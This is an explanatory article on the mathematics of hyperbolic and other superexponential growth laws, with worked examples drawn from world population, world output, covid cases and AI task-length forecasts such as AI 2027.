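# Hyperbolic growth, and how the form of the growth rate determines the growth path

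## What a growth rate is and how it fixes a path

Hyperbolic growth is growth at a percentage rate proportional to the size of whatever is growing. When the quantity doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and a quantity that kept growing this way would become infinite on a finite date. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and the quantity stays finite on every date. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population and to gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services that the world produces in a year. Since no population can be infinite, a hyperbola that fits past population must stop fitting before the date when it becomes infinite. There is now a similar debate about the shape of growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, though that data series is much shorter.

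Two quantities both stand at 100 today and are growing at 1% a year. The first keeps growing at 1%, while the second's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, reaching 2% when the quantity is 200 and 4% when it is 400. After ten years they stand at 110.5 and 111.1, a difference that errors in historical statistics could easily hide. After fifty years they stand at 165 and 200, and after ninety at 246 and 1,000. After a century the first is at 272 and the second has become infinite.

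### Size, absolute increase and growth rate

The size (or level) of a quantity, written x, is how much of it there is, in people or in dollars of yearly output. The absolute increase, dx/dt, is the amount added per unit of time. The growth rate, g, is the absolute increase divided by the current size, (dx/dt)/x, usually in percent per year. For example, the world held 8.25 billion people in October 2025, 69 million more than a year earlier, according to United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Dividing this absolute increase by the 8.18 billion people at the start of that year gives a growth rate of 0.84%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which at a steady 0.84% a year would be a little more than 80 years.

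The absolute increase and the growth rate can move in opposite directions for decades. According to StatisticsTimes' *World population*, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.28% in 1963, but the absolute increase did not peak until 1990, at about 93.7 million people. The 1990 rate was lower, but it applied to a much larger population. Ortiz-Ospina concludes in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026) that world population is still growing but not exponentially, because its growth rate has more than halved since 1963.

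A growth rate can also be compounded either yearly or continuously. If 100 people increase at 12% a year, yearly compounding gives 112 after one year. Continuous compounding applies the 12% rate to the population as it grows during the year, and One Mathematical Cat's online lesson *Exponential Growth and Decay* calculates the result as 112.7. Statistical agencies use both conventions. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page gives a continuous formula for population and the labour force, but recommends yearly compounding for most economic series because statisticians measure those only at intervals. At low rates the choice hardly matters, since a continuous 1% is the same growth as 1.005% compounded yearly. It matters a good deal at the rates a hyperbola reaches near its end. For example, a quantity that doubles every year has a yearly compounded rate of 100% and a continuous rate of 69.3%.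 The formulas below use the continuous rate.

### Two meanings of "in proportion to its size"

Textbooks often describe exponential growth in words that could also describe hyperbolic growth, because "growth rate" can mean either the absolute increase per unit of time or the percentage increase. *Introduction to differential equations*, a section of a university textbook, assumes of bacteria in a dish that "the rate of growth of the bacteria is proportional to the population". Here the rate is the absolute increase, in bacteria per second, so the population grows exponentially. The economist Kremer (1993), writing about human numbers since prehistory, tests the prediction that the "population growth rate will be proportional to the level of population". His rate is the percentage increase, so the predicted growth is much faster than exponential.

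Exponential growth is "proportional to size" if one means the absolute increase and "independent of size" if one means the percentage increase. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses the second sense to describe the model that goes back to Thomas Malthus, in which a population increases by a fixed proportion over a given period, whatever its size. One Mathematical Cat reserves "growth rate" for the absolute increase and calls the percentage the "relative growth rate". Economists and demographers generally drop the "relative", and "growth rate" below always means the percentage.

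Numbers make the difference plain. Each cell gives the yearly absolute increase and, after it, the growth rate.

| Size | Constant absolute increase (linear growth) | Constant growth rate (exponential growth) | Growth rate proportional to size (hyperbolic growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
| 400 | 1 (0.25%) | 4 (1%) | 16 (4%) |

In the hyperbolic column, doubling the size quadruples the absolute increase, because there are twice as many members and each adds twice as much. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) compares the two kinds of growth per person. Under hyperbolic growth, each additional person or dollar adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas under exponential growth an additional person adds nothing to it, so the growth rate divided by population falls as the population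 grows. A bacterium in a half-empty dish divides at the same pace whether it has a hundred neighbours or a thousand. Hyperbolic growth would require it to divide faster as its neighbours multiplied, and nothing in the bacterial example would cause that.

### From the growth rate to the path

A growth law is a rule that fixes the growth rate at every moment. It takes the form of a differential equation, which is an equation that contains an unknown function and that function's derivative. One example is dx/dt = 0.01x, which means that at every instant the quantity is growing by 1% of its current size per year. The solution is a whole path, x(t), that satisfies the equation at every moment, rather than a single number. Such a path can be hard to find, but a proposed one is easy to check by putting it into the equation and seeing whether the two sides agree. Usually many paths satisfy the equation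 (100 growing at 1% does, and so does 5,000 growing at 1%), and the starting size determines which one the quantity follows.

For growth laws it helps to follow the natural logarithm of the size, ln x, instead of the size itself. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Going from 100 to 101 adds 0.00995 to ln x, and so does going from 1,000 to 1,010, because both are increases of 1%. Calculus makes this exact. The derivative of ln x with respect to x is 1/x, so by the chain rule

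d(ln x)/dt = (1/x) · (dx/dt) = g.

The logarithm of the size rises at a speed equal to the growth rate. Adding up all the rises between time 0 and time t gives

ln x(t) − ln x(0) = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds,

and undoing the logarithm gives the general solution

x(t) = x(0) · exp( ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds ).

The integral is the area under a graph of the growth rate against time, and nothing else about the rate's history affects the quantity's final value. Suppose a quantity grows at 1% for fifty years and then at 3% for fifty. The area is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the quantity multiplies by e², or about 7.4. A century at a steady 2% gives the same multiple, as does growth at 3% for the first fifty years and 1% for the next fifty.

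The formula also shows that x can become infinite on a finite date, called the blow-up date, only if the area under the growth rate up to that date is infinite. If the growth rate stays below some ceiling, however high, the area under it over any finite time is finite. A quantity that never grows faster than 1,000% a year can therefore become enormous, but it has no blow-up date.

A time law gives the growth rate as a function of the date, and a size law gives it as a function of the current size. With a time law, one can calculate the path by putting the rate into the formula and integrating. This doesn't work directly with a size law, because the integral then contains the unknown path.

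Nielsen (2017), in *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories*, notes that no single method solves all equations of the second type. The paper bases its forecasting method on the claim that fluctuations in growth rates have no essential effect on the trend. For time laws the general solution supports this, since a year at 3% and a year at 1% produce the same total growth as two years at 2%. For size laws the claim is less safe, because a decade of unusually fast growth leaves a larger quantity, which then grows faster.

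### A constant rate

When the growth rate is a constant g, the area under it after t years is gt, and the general solution becomes x(t) = x(0)·e^(gt), which is exponential growth. The derivative of x(0)·e^(gt) is g·x(0)·e^(gt), or g times x, so it satisfies the equation. In the textbook's bacterial example, there are 100 bacteria at the start and 200 ten seconds later, so the growth rate is (ln 2)/10, or about 6.9% per second. After a minute, the population in the model has doubled six times and reached 6,400.

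Setting e^(gT) equal to 2 gives the doubling time, T = (ln 2)/g, or about 0.693/g. T doesn't depend on the starting size, so an exponentially growing quantity takes as long to go from 100 to 200 as from a million to two million. At 1% a year the doubling time is about 69 years, and at 2% it is about 35. The rule of 70 therefore estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage rate.

The rule depends on a steady growth rate. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an economics textbook, applies the rule to income per person in China, which grew at a compound average of 4.52% a year between 1960 and 2010. The rule gives a doubling time of 15.5 years. The first doubling after 1960 took 22 years, and income almost doubled again in the next 13.

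Exponential growth can be slow. CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer by Oxford medical statisticians, criticizes the use of "exponential" as a synonym for "fast", when the word describes how the speed changes. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes the human population of some ten thousand years ago as growing exponentially with a growth time, 1/g, of about 2,800 years. That is a growth rate of under 0.04% a year and a doubling time of about 1,900 years.

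### Reading a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, which economists also call a ratio scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 covers the same height as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. If height is measured as ln x, the slope of the curve is the growth rate. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher rate. Linear growth is a curve that flattens over time. Superexponential growth, which is growth at a rising rate, curves upwards, and hyperbolic growth becomes steeper without limit as it approaches its blow-up date.

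A plot of the logarithm of size can look nearly straight even when the growth rate changes a lot. CEBM plots the UK's confirmed covid-19 cases this way for the month before the lockdown of 23 March 2020, when the total went from 11 to 12,647, and fits a straight line with a slope of 0.251 per day, a doubling time of 2.76 days. It calls the description of the growth as exponential not exactly right but not far wrong. Its table shows that growth slowed, with the total doubling about every two and a half days up to 13 March and about every four days in the last ten. Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, recommends calculating the growth rate directly wherever the data are good enough, because curves that fit the same sizes equally well can have growth rates that fall, hold steady or rise.

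Experiments disagree on whether the public reads these graphs better on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, a study of about 2,000 participants, those who saw a linear scale understood the graphs better and made better predictions. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people with a logarithmic scale misread its small tick marks but were better at comparing the future growth of two curves. About 40% of those with a linear scale got that comparison wrong.

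*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) reports that US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (The Conversable Economist 2026) describes a graph of the series, which departs from a 2% trend line during the Great Depression and the wartime rebound and then rejoins it. At that pace, income multiplies about twentyfold in 150 years with no lasting change in the growth rate. If the growth rate had instead been proportional to income, starting from 2% in 1870, income per person would have become infinite around 1920. This is strong evidence against a size law, in which the growth rate depends on the level, for income per person in one rich country. It is much weaker evidence against a size law for the whole world, because a single country can use inventions made anywhere and its own size need not set its growth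 rate.

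## When the growth rate is proportional to size

One cannot integrate a size law directly, but a change of variable gets round the difficulty when the rate is proportional to size. The law is

g = a·x,

where the constant a is the amount that each unit of size adds to the growth rate. Since g is (dx/dt)/x, multiplying both sides by x gives the absolute increase:

dx/dt = a·x².

The trick is to follow the reciprocal, 1/x, instead of x. By the chain rule its derivative is −1/x² times dx/dt. Substituting a·x² for dx/dt makes the squares cancel:

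d(1/x)/dt = −(1/x²) · a·x² = −a.

So the reciprocal falls by the same amount every year, however large the quantity has become. From a starting size x(0),

1/x(t) = 1/x(0) − a·t.

A line that falls at a constant speed reaches zero, and this one does so at the time T = 1/(a·x(0)). In terms of T the line is 1/x = a·(T − t), and turning it upside down gives the path:

x(t) = 1/(a·(T − t)).

This curve is a hyperbola, and T is its blow-up date. As 1/x falls to zero at T, it passes through every positive value, so x passes every finite size before T. For example, once 1/x is below a millionth, x is above a million. Under exponential growth 1/x also falls, but each year it loses a fixed proportion of what remains, so it never reaches zero.

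Along the hyperbola, the growth rate a·x equals 1/(T − t), where T − t is the time left. The area under the growth rate curve from time 0 to t is ln(T/(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T, as it must for x to become infinite at T.

### One century, doubling by doubling

If a quantity again starts out growing at 1% a year, this time from size 1, then a is 0.01 and T is 100 years.

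| Year | Size when the rate is proportional to size | Its growth rate | Its reciprocal | Size at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 0.25 | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 0.125 | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | 0.0625 | 2.55 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 0.01 | 2.69 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 2.72 |

One day before the century ends, the size is about 36,500, and one second before the end, it is about 3.2 billion. With time measured in centuries, the problem is dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1, the opening example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up*. The solution given there, x = 1/(1 − t), has a vertical asymptote at t = 1.

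Each doubling of the size halves the reciprocal. Since the reciprocal falls at a constant speed, each doubling uses up half of the time left. The doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, and their sum is finite:

50 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 50 · 2 = 100.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, compare hyperbolic growth with Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow must cover half the distance to its target, then half of what remains, and so on forever. The arrow arrives because infinitely many steps can add up to a finite distance. Similarly, a hyperbolic quantity doubles infinitely many times in a finite time.

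Their example uses a cruder law. A population of two grows at 2% until it doubles, when the rate jumps to 4%, and the rate jumps again at each later doubling. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and the infinite series of doublings takes 69.3. Under the continuous law, a quantity growing at 2% doubles in 25 years, because its rate rises towards 4% during the first doubling, and it becomes infinite in 50. Both versions give the same date for infinite size if we start from measured doubling times, but their dates differ by 19 years if we start from a measured growth rate of 2%.

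### The time left, and what happens when it runs out

The time left before blow-up is one divided by the current growth rate. Von Hoerner (1975) applied this to the world's population in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, a study of whether emigration into space could relieve overcrowding. He estimated from two thousand years of data that each additional billion people adds half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate. For the 1972 population of 3.73 billion, this gives a growth rate of about 1.9% and a blow-up 54 years later, in 2026.

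On a hyperbola the time left shrinks by one year every year, so the rule is easy to check. By 2025 it should have given about one year. The actual growth rate of 0.84% gave 119 years, so the population had stopped following the curve long before.

Von Hoerner expected "some drastic change within the next few decades", not an infinite population. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* similarly treats singularities as mathematical idealisations that signal an abrupt change of regime. Course notes from NYU conclude only that the differential equation stops being an accurate model at some time before T. The mathematics supports no more than this, since the law must fail before T but could fail gradually, or well before T.

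How close a quantity can get to T depends on what stops it. A limit on size takes effect very late. Von Hoerner calculated that the Earth, with all its land under wheat or something equally nutritious, could feed about 180 billion people, 48 times the 1972 population. On the hyperbola, the population would reach that limit after 53 of the 54 years between 1972 and T, since a quantity that has grown 48-fold has a 48th of its time left. If the growth rate had instead risen to 3% and stayed there, reaching the same limit would have taken 129 years. A limit on the growth rate takes effect much earlier. If human populations could never grow faster than 4% a year, for example, they would have to stop following the hyperbola at least 25 years before T.

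An infinite value is at least meaningful for some quantities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its developers expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and infer that the trend should at some point go to infinity. That would be a reason to choose a curve with a blow-up date, but it doesn't determine the curve or the date.

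After T, the formula still gives values, such as −2 at year 150 of the worked example, but they don't describe the growing quantity. The MIT notes treat the curves before and after the asymptote as two separate solutions because no path connects them.

### Other powers of size

The growth rate need not rise one for one with size. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a more general law to study gross world product:

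g = s·x^B, or equivalently dx/dt = s·x^(1+B).

The constant s sets the overall pace, and the scale exponent B determines how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If the size rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B percent. With B = 1, this is the hyperbolic law, with s in place of a. With B = 0.5, the size must quadruple for the growth rate to double, and with B = 0, the growth rate is constant.

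The derivation runs as before, with x^(−B) in the role of the reciprocal:

d(x^(−B))/dt = −B · x^(−B−1) · s·x^(1+B) = −B·s.

For any B above 0, then, x^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

T = 1/(B · s · x(0)^B).

Solving for x gives the path,

x(t) = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B).

In *World Population Growth*, Smith and Moore (2004) give students the same problem in different notation. They separate the variables, which means moving everything that contains the population to one side of the equation before integrating.

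The rule for the time left generalises too. At every moment x^(−B) equals s·B·(T − t). Dividing both sides by s·B gives T − t = 1/(B·s·x^B), and since s·x^B is the current growth rate,

time left = 1/(B·g).

At 2% growth, the blow-up date is therefore 50 years away if B = 1 and 100 years away if B = 0.5. Under this law, the logarithm of the growth rate rises B times as fast as the logarithm of the size, so dg/dt = B·g², and 1/g falls by B years every year. Since 1/g starts at 50 years, it reaches zero after 50 years if B = 1 and after 100 if B = 0.5. The equation dg/dt = B·g² is the hyperbolic law with g in place of x, so the growth rate follows a hyperbola for every positive B, even when the size does not.

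Halving either B or today's growth rate doubles the time left. B is much harder to measure than today's growth rate because it requires a long record of sizes and growth rates. The starting size and s affect the time left only through the growth rate they produce.

Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive power, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. A law with a blow-up date can therefore be indistinguishable in data from one without, even though the two are mathematically distinct. If a quantity grows at 2% today and the power B is 0.01, the blow-up date is 5,000 years away. After a century the quantity has multiplied by 7.54, compared with 7.39 under steady exponential growth, a difference too small to detect in most historical series.

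A power law becomes a straight line with slope −1/B on a graph where both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis measures the time left before the blow-up date. A plain-language account of Roodman's work, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, extends such a line for world output towards a blow-up date of 2047. Output would reach $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Cutting the time left by a factor of ten multiplies output by about 61, which corresponds to a B of about 0.56. The blow-up date is infinitely far along the axis, because each tenfold cut in the time left covers the same distance on the graph.

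### Doublings that shorten by a fixed fraction

Forecasters who use these curves often state the same law without mentioning a growth rate, by saying that each doubling takes a certain fraction, q, less time than the one before.

Under g = s·x^B, each doubling of the size multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. The time left is 1/(B·g), so each doubling divides it by 2^B, and the doubling itself takes up the difference. Every doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long as the previous one. Setting 2^(−B) equal to 1 − q gives

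B = log₂(1/(1 − q)).

If the first doubling takes D years, the blow-up date follows from the geometric series:

T = D + D(1 − q) + D(1 − q)² + … = D/q.

When q is a half, B is 1 and the time left until the date is twice the length of the first doubling, as in the worked example. When q is 10%, B is about 0.15 and the time left is ten times the length of the first doubling. The statement about doublings fixes the size only at the moments when a doubling is complete. The power law is the smooth curve through those points on which doubling times shorten in the same way from any starting size. For a quantity that starts out growing at 1% a year, the two descriptions match up as follows.

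| Scale exponent B | First doubling | Cut at each later doubling | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 69.3 years | none | none |
| 0.15 | 65.8 years | 10% | year 658 |
| 0.5 | 58.6 years | 29% | year 200 |
| 1 (hyperbolic) | 50 years | 50% | year 100 |
| 2 | 37.5 years | 75% | year 50 |

The 10% case comes from AI forecasting. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025, relies partly on a projection of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. One version starts at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and makes each later doubling 10% shorter. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, turns this description into an equation that becomes infinite at D/q, here 45 months. Twenty doublings, enough to get from 15 minutes to 30 years, take 39.5 months,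 and infinitely many more fit into the remaining 5.5 months. For 2030 the equation gives a complex number, because it raises a negative number to a fractional power. The forecasters used the curve only up to a threshold and then switched methods, so they never relied on those values.

Titotal objects that the blow-up date doesn't depend on the starting length. A reader who changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got superhuman AI programmers at a median date of 2035. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but not of the growth law. The calculation took the first doubling time as a separate input, so changing the starting length while keeping 4.5 months meant choosing a much larger s. If s is held fixed, a smaller quantity grows more slowly. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes almost 36 doublings, each taking 10% less time than the one before, so the first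 would take about 16 years and the blow-up would be about 163 years away. The remaining criticism is that the date depends entirely on D and q. If the doubling time is off by half, so is the time until the blow-up, and titotal notes that the forecasters gave no uncertainty for the 10%.

Historical doubling times are less regular than any such rule. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to list the doubling times of world output since the year 0 as 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Each was on average about 45% shorter than the one before, but the individual reductions ranged from zero to two thirds, and the next doubling took 20 years. The post then describes a hypothetical in which acceleration resumes, with doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. If each further doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many more would take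 a total of six months.

Nielsen, in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, argues against using doubling times for anything but exponential growth. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is always half the time left before the blow-up date, so it changes constantly. On one of his curves it is 540 years in the year 1000, 490 years in 1100 and 40 years in 2000. His warning applies to projecting a single doubling time forward as if it were fixed. A series of doubling times is more useful, because on a hyperbola they shrink along a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. The 2018 lecture slides *modeling hyperexponential growth*, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, plot the doubling times of world population this way and show a roughly straight decline. The lecturer first marked each doubling at the end of its period, then switched to the middle. On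 an exact hyperbola, the switch changes the slope of the line but not the date at which it reaches zero.

### The apparent take-off

On an ordinary graph a hyperbola looks almost flat for a long time and then almost vertical. The same growth law holds throughout, and the date when the curve seems to turn upward depends on how the graph is drawn.

On a square graph of the worked example that spans a century, the take-off can be defined as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees. That point falls in year 68 if the vertical axis goes up to 10, year 90 if it goes up to 100, and year 97 if it goes up to 1,000. No axis is the right one, because size multiplied by time left is always 100. The last ten years therefore look exactly like the whole century when they are stretched to the same width and the vertical axis goes ten times as high. An exponential curve also has an elbow that moves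 with the axis, but on a logarithmic vertical scale it becomes a straight line, while the hyperbola still bends. The hyperbola's growth rate is itself a hyperbola, so its graph bends too.

The same arithmetic explains why each successive billion people arrived faster. When population grows hyperbolically, the time needed to go from N billion to N + 1 billion is proportional to 1/N − 1/(N + 1). With von Hoerner's constant, the second billion should take 100 years, the third 33, the fourth 17, the fifth 10 and the sixth 7. Johansen and Sornette give the actual intervals as 123, 33, 14, 13 and 12 years. An unchanging law accounts for most of the fall from 123 years to 14, but the last two intervals are longer than the law predicts.

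Sornette and Cauwels write that hyperbolic growth in financial bubbles can be deceptive because its slope is gentler than that of exponential growth for most of its course. In the worked example, the hyperbola is ahead from the beginning because the two curves start at the same growth rate. If they instead share their first and last points, as they roughly do when both are fitted to the same data, the hyperbola lies below the exponential in between. An exponential that goes from 1 to 10 in ninety years grows at 2.56% a year throughout. The hyperbola between the same points doesn't reach that rate until year 61, when its size is 2.6 and the exponential's is 4.8. Sornette and Cauwels find this pattern in the price of Bitcoin up to November 2013. The best-fitting exponential grows by almost 700% a year, which is much too fast for most of the period and too slow for the end.

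Nielsen recommends plotting 1/x against time, which turns the hyperbola into a falling straight line with no takeoff point. A real change in the law, such as an invention that made each additional person add more to the growth rate, would show up as a bend. He uses this to argue against unified growth theory, in which the economist Oded Galor divides economic history into three regimes with different mechanisms. The geometry proves that a single mechanism can produce a slow period followed by a fast one, but judging whether history had only one requires checking how closely the data follow a straight line.

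The reciprocal graph also makes recent changes hard to see. Sizes of 50 and 100 differ by a factor of two, but their reciprocals, 0.02 and 0.01, are almost indistinguishable on an axis that runs from 0 to 1. Von Hoerner plotted the reciprocal of world population from 1700 and saw no sign of levelling off up to 1970, although the growth rate had peaked in 1963. The reciprocal also follows a straight line only if B is 1. If B is 0.5, it falls ever more slowly, and in the worked example its rate of decline has halved by year 100. Anyone expecting a straight line would conclude that growth was weakening, although the law had not changed.

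*Hyperbolic growth* suggests measuring time in doublings instead of years. Under any power law, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, 2^B, so growth accelerates steadily when measured this way. According to the post, about half of economic history then falls in the periods of rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy's graph has a logarithmic axis for time left, and both revolutions appear on it as small deviations from a straight line. But a scale that fits twelve thousand years on one page would also make a real change in the growth law look small.

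## Other growth laws: rates that rise with time, rise with the logarithm of size, or fall with size

A growth rate can also rise simply because time passes, whatever the size. In the simplest case it gains the same amount, k, every year:

g = g₀ + k·t.

The area under this line after t years is g₀t + kt²/2, so the general solution gives

x(t) = x(0) · exp(g₀t + kt²/2).

On a logarithmic scale the path is a parabola. Nielsen calls this second-order exponential growth. If k is negative, the parabola opens downwards, so the quantity peaks and then shrinks. If k is positive, each doubling is shorter than the one before. For example, if the growth rate starts at 1% and rises by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, the first four doublings take 54.5, 39.8, 32.9 and 28.7 years. There is still no blow-up date, because the growth rate is finite on every date. The hundredth doubling ends in year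 1,082, and the end dates of later doublings increase without limit.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies feedback loops in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and uses this law to warn that rising growth rates need not mean hyperbolic growth. For example, if a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), which stays finite at all times. The three figures also fit a power law poorly. The rate first doubles while the size rises by about 15%, then rises by half while the size rises by about 25%, so the scale exponent B would have to drop from nearly 5 to below 2.

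### A rate that grows exponentially

Suppose instead that the growth rate itself grows at a constant rate c:

g = g₀·e^(ct).

The area is now (g₀/c)·(e^(ct) − 1), and the path is

x(t) = x(0) · exp( (g₀/c)·(e^(ct) − 1) ).

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(x/x(0)) = (g₀e^(ct) − g₀)/c. The first term in the bracket is the current growth rate, so

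g = g₀ + c·ln(x/x(0)).

The same path therefore satisfies both a time law and a size law. In the size law, the growth rate rises linearly with the logarithm of size, so each doubling of size adds the same amount, c·ln 2, to the rate, whereas on a hyperbola each doubling of size doubles the rate. Dates and sizes along one undisturbed path are not enough to determine which of the two laws produced it.

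In the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population history, as Roodman describes it, the growth rates of population and technology depend linearly on the logarithms of both. A larger population speeds up technology, and higher output per person speeds up population growth, while technological advance also slows population growth directly. The solutions are double exponentials and never reach infinity. Kremer adapted the model, using powers of size in place of logarithms, and obtained hyperbolic growth. The two models explain history in much the same way, but only Kremer's has a blow-up date, because of its different functional form.

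One can also argue for the logarithm directly. Ord imagines a population of AI researchers in which each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, because researchers benefit only weakly from each other's work. He notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil defended the same form in 2003, partly because it avoids an infinity, which would be impossible in a finite world.

### Four laws from the same start

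In the table below, every law starts at size 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year. Under the three rising laws, the growth rate also starts rising at the same pace, so k is 0.01 percentage points a year and c is 1% a year. Each cell gives the size, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Year | Constant rate | Rate linear in time | Rate exponential in time | Rate proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
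| 25 | 1.28 (1%) | 1.325 (1.25%) | 1.328 (1.28%) | 1.33 (1.33%) |
| 50 | 1.65 (1%) | 1.87 (1.5%) | 1.91 (1.65%) | 2 (2%) |
| 75 | 2.1 (1%) | 2.8 (1.75%) | 3.1 (2.1%) | 4 (4%) |
| 100 | 2.7 (1%) | 4.5 (2%) | 5.6 (2.7%) | infinite |
| 200 | 7.4 (1%) | 55 (3%) | 595 (7.4%) | no value |

After 25 years the paths of the three rising laws are within 0.7% of each other, so a 1% error in the data would hide the difference between the hyperbola, which becomes infinite 75 years later, and the other two, which never do. By year 75 the gap is large. The ratio of the acceleration dg/dt to g² describes how the paths separate. It can be calculated at any moment for any law, and under the power law, where dg/dt = B·g², it always equals B. The ratio starts at 1 for all three rising laws. By year 75 it is still 1 on the hyperbola, but it has fallen to 0.33 for the rate linear in time and 0.47 for the rate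 exponential in time.

Growth laws can also be hard to tell apart in real data. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) fits carbon dioxide data for 1850–1954 and 1959–2009 with both an exponential model and a power law that becomes infinite at a finite date. In both periods the two curves are almost indistinguishable and fit about equally well.

Long histories make the laws easier to tell apart, because their paths also diverge backwards in time. A thousand years before the start, the hyperbola is at 0.09. The double exponential never falls below 0.37, since its growth rate shrinks towards zero further back in time. The rate that is linear in time is zero a century before the start and negative earlier, so the quantity would have been shrinking until then. That law can describe a few generations of acceleration, but not ten thousand years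 of growth that was positive on average throughout.

### The condition for a blow-up date

For a size law there is an exact test. Write the growth rate as g(x) and suppose that it is positive at every size from x(0) upwards. The size then always rises, so the quantity reaches each size at exactly one time, and one can treat time as a function of size. Since dx/dt = x·g(x), turning the fraction over gives dt/dx = 1/(x·g(x)). The time needed to reach a size X is the sum of the times needed for all the small increases on the way:

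t(X) = ∫ dx/(x·g(x)), from x(0) to X.

As X rises, t(X) rises too, and only two things can happen. Either t(X) stays below some limit T however large X becomes, in which case the quantity passes every finite size before T and blows up there. Or t(X) eventually exceeds every date, in which case the quantity is still finite on any date one names. The blow-up date is therefore

T = ∫ dx/(x·g(x)), from x(0) to infinity,

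and it exists only if this integral is finite. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits the result to the mathematician W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898.

The test is easier to apply with u = ln x as the variable. Since du = dx/x, the integral becomes

T = ∫ du/g, from ln x(0) to infinity.

At its current growth rate, the quantity takes a time 1/g to multiply by e (about 2.72). If the rate is proportional to the logarithm of size, g = c·u with u = ln x, the integral of 1/(c·u) is (ln u)/c, which grows without limit, so there is no blow-up date. If the rate is proportional to the square of the logarithm, g = c·u², the integral from u₀ = ln x(0) to infinity is finite, and its value, 1/(c·u₀), is the time until blow-up.

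If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of size, successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the rate is proportional to the square of the logarithm, they shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

All the rising laws in the table belong to one family, which shows where the boundary lies:

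g = g₀ · (1 + ln(x/x(0))/p)^p.

With p = 1/2, this is the growth rate that rises linearly with time, written as a function of size. With p = 1, it is the double exponential. As p grows without limit, the bracket raised to the power p approaches x/x(0), which gives the hyperbola. Every member of the family starts with the same growth rate and the same acceleration. If growth starts at 1% a year, x becomes infinite in year 100·p/(p − 1) when p is above 1, and stays finite at all times otherwise. This happens in year 1,100 for p = 1.1, year 200 for p = 2, and year 100 for the hyperbola.

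The path exp(t/(1 − t)), which ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* presents as an example of hyperbolic growth, belongs to this family. It becomes infinite at t = 1. Written as a function of time, its growth rate is 1/(1 − t)², so the infinity is already in the assumed rate. Written as a function of size, the rate is (1 + ln x)², and the logarithm of the size follows a hyperbola while the size itself rises much faster. With a tenth of the time left, the size is about 8,100, compared with 10 for a true hyperbola with the same start and blow-up date. Ord describes such growth as faster than any hyperbola but less "explosive", because less of it happens in the final moment.

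No growth law marks the exact boundary between laws that blow up in finite time and laws that don't. If the growth rate is proportional to ln x · ln(ln x), x has no blow-up date, but squaring the last factor gives it one. Multiplying the original rate by ln(ln(ln x)) still gives no blow-up date, while squaring that new factor does, and the pattern continues with each further logarithm.

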